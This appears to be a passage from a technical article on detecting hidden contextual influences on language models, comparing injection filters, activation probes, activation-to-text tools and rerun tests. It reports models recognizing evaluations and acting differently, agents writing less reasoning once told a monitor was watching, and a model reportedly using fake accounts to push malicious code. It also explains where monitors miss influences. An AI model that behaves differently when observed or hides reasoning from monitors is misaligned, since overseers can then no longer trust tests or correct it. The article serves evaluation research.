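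Batches of unlabeled items would cause the same problem. Xie and Alanwar found that even randomly chosen neighbors can change decisions. If each of 25 answers had an independent 15% chance of changing, 98% of batches would have at least one changed decision, and the detector would flag nearly all of them. A filter must therefore target something narrower, such as commands, false claims or an improbable concentration of similar messages.

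To measure what a particular filter misses, a developer could test it on three versions of the same product page, one with an added command, one with an unsupported endorsement and one with a neutral sentence of equal length. A second test could compare how often the filter flags randomly chosen customer messages and messages picked because they change an answer. If the rates are equal, the filter doesn't protect against messages being selected this way.

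### Probes: looking for a known signal

Evaluators with access to a model's internals can look for traces of an influence there. The cheapest tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the vectors it computes at each position. In its simplest form it calculates

$$\text{score}=w\cdot h+b$$

where h is one of those vectors, and w and b come from training on labeled examples. The calculation takes so little time that a company can run it on all of a model's traffic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, before a model that reviews the activity and an agent that investigates it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model games the scoring of a task.

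Training a probe to detect the influence of context would require examples in which that influence is known, and those have to come from reruns. The evaluator could run many queries with and without the complaints about the freezing app, record which answers changed, and train the probe to detect those cases. The probe could then check new transcripts without further reruns, but it might not detect a different influence.

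A probe trained to distinguish prompts with the complaints from prompts without them would learn to detect the complaints' presence rather than their influence on the answer. Any model that reads twenty messages about a freezing app will probably represent that topic somewhere, whether or not its answer depends on it. Models can also represent information they have trouble using. Some rearranged their representations of words to match a hidden grid but struggled to use the new arrangement.

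### Translating activations into text

Other tools, such as the Jacobian lens, can show an evaluator something unexpected. The lens lists concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, though they call the work preliminary.

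Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, go further and produce whole descriptions. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to turn an activation h into a text z, and the other, a shortened copy, learns to reconstruct h from the text alone. Training reduces the average squared error

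$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

where ĥ(z) is the reconstruction. A text that captures more of the activation allows a better reconstruction, so the descriptions can become informative even though nobody knows the correct description in advance.

The method helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian without being asked to. The descriptions suggested that subtle, misleading cues had led the model to treat the user as a native Russian speaker. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They traced the behavior to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

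Here, cues steered the model without an instruction, although they were in the query and not in neighboring material. The tool produced a possible explanation, which the researchers tested by changing the prompt and inspecting the training data.

The researchers also tested whether a description corresponds to something the model uses. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its activations indicated a plan to end on "rabbit". They rewrote the description around a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

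However, the descriptions often contain errors. A description of a passage about a historical dynasty might include a king whom the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at several neighboring positions are more likely to be true. A description such as "complaints about software" is therefore better evidence for an evaluator than a supposed quotation from one complaint.

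A description may also omit a small influence. The finished tools account for 60–80% of the variation in activations. Suppose the complaints shift a vector by a tenth of its typical distance from the average. Because the error is squared, the shift accounts for only 1% of the variation, so omitting the complaints from the description barely increases the training error. A shift of that size could still change a close decision.

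Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the tool on a known influence by giving it to AI agents investigating a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with the tool found the root cause of the misbehavior more effectively than agents without it, but the researchers had planted that cause in the training, not in the prompt. An equivalent test for context would take unlabeled messages that reruns have shown to change an answer and count how often the descriptions point to them. Doing the same for messages that changed nothing would give the false-alarm rate.

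Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that investigators of misbehavior often need to determine which contextual factors drove a model's decisions. Lindsey also worries that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally, and therefore sees a more urgent need to improve and deploy tools that inspect activations. These tools can already help find problems that the other methods miss, but Anthropic does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

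### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Influences the model mentions | Silent influences; it may also point to a false cause | A person or a second model to read each transcript |
| Injection filter | Text that resembles a command | Claims, opinions and ordinary unlabeled items | Training examples, then one quick scan of each text |
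| Probe | The signal it was trained on | Other influences, and possibly whether the model used the information | Access to activations and labeled examples, then very little computation |
| Activation-to-text tool | Themes nobody thought to look for | Small shifts; many details are false | Access to activations, training two extra models, and generating text for each activation |

Outside evaluators usually can't see a commercial model's activations, and some providers show only a summary of its reasoning. Without this access, rerunning the query may be the only practical way to detect an influence the model doesn't mention. Evaluators with full access can use the methods that take less compute to select transcripts and suggest causes, then confirm those causes with reruns.

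### When the prompt looks like a test

The text that evaluators write into a prompt can also influence the model. A tidy scenario with invented company names and a conveniently exposed password is evidence that the situation is a test, even though it gives no instruction. If the model behaves differently in tests, these details affect what it does.

Current models often recognize when they are being tested. In one AISI alignment test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of episodes, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognize tests. When OpenAI told its agents that a monitor was watching, they wrote noticeably less reasoning.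 The statement contained no instruction, yet it reduced the evidence available to the monitor.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure than whether a model considers the possibility of a test. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases where the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. It found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5, though errors in the tools affect these results. cheema's main objection is that Anthropic did not report how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

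Without that information, a result from a test can't be carried over to deployment. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of episodes that it treats as tests and 10% of those it treats as real. If it treats 96% of test episodes and 5% of deployment episodes as tests, the observed rates are

$$0.96\times1\%+0.04\times10\%\approx1.4\%\quad\text{in testing}$$

$$0.05\times1\%+0.95\times10\%\approx9.6\%\quad\text{in deployment}$$

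The test would understate the problem sevenfold. These numbers are invented, and AISI's 96% measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it acted on it. Testing will instead overstate the danger if a model attacks because it believes the victims are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating misbehavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

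The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in replays of the security incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the better behavior.

Analyzing only the episodes in which the model didn't mention a possible test helps little. If the model mentions one in 96% of episodes, a run of 1,000 leaves 40. Even if the model behaved well in all 40, its true rate of misbehavior could be as high as 7% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). These episodes may also be unusual in other ways, and the model may have recognized some of them as tests without writing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6. Their tool detected it more often in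 evaluation transcripts than in real use, and less often after they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic.

Comparing prompts with and without the unlabeled material avoids part of the problem, because both contain the evaluator's own wording. But the material can make a prompt look artificial, as twenty nearly identical complaints might. Its effect may also differ in real use. An evaluator can check this by running the comparison twice, once in the test scenario and once in prompts rebuilt from real traffic. If the complaints raise the share of "technical fault" answers by 5 percentage points in the test scenario and by 35 in the realistic prompts, the test scenario missed most of the effect.
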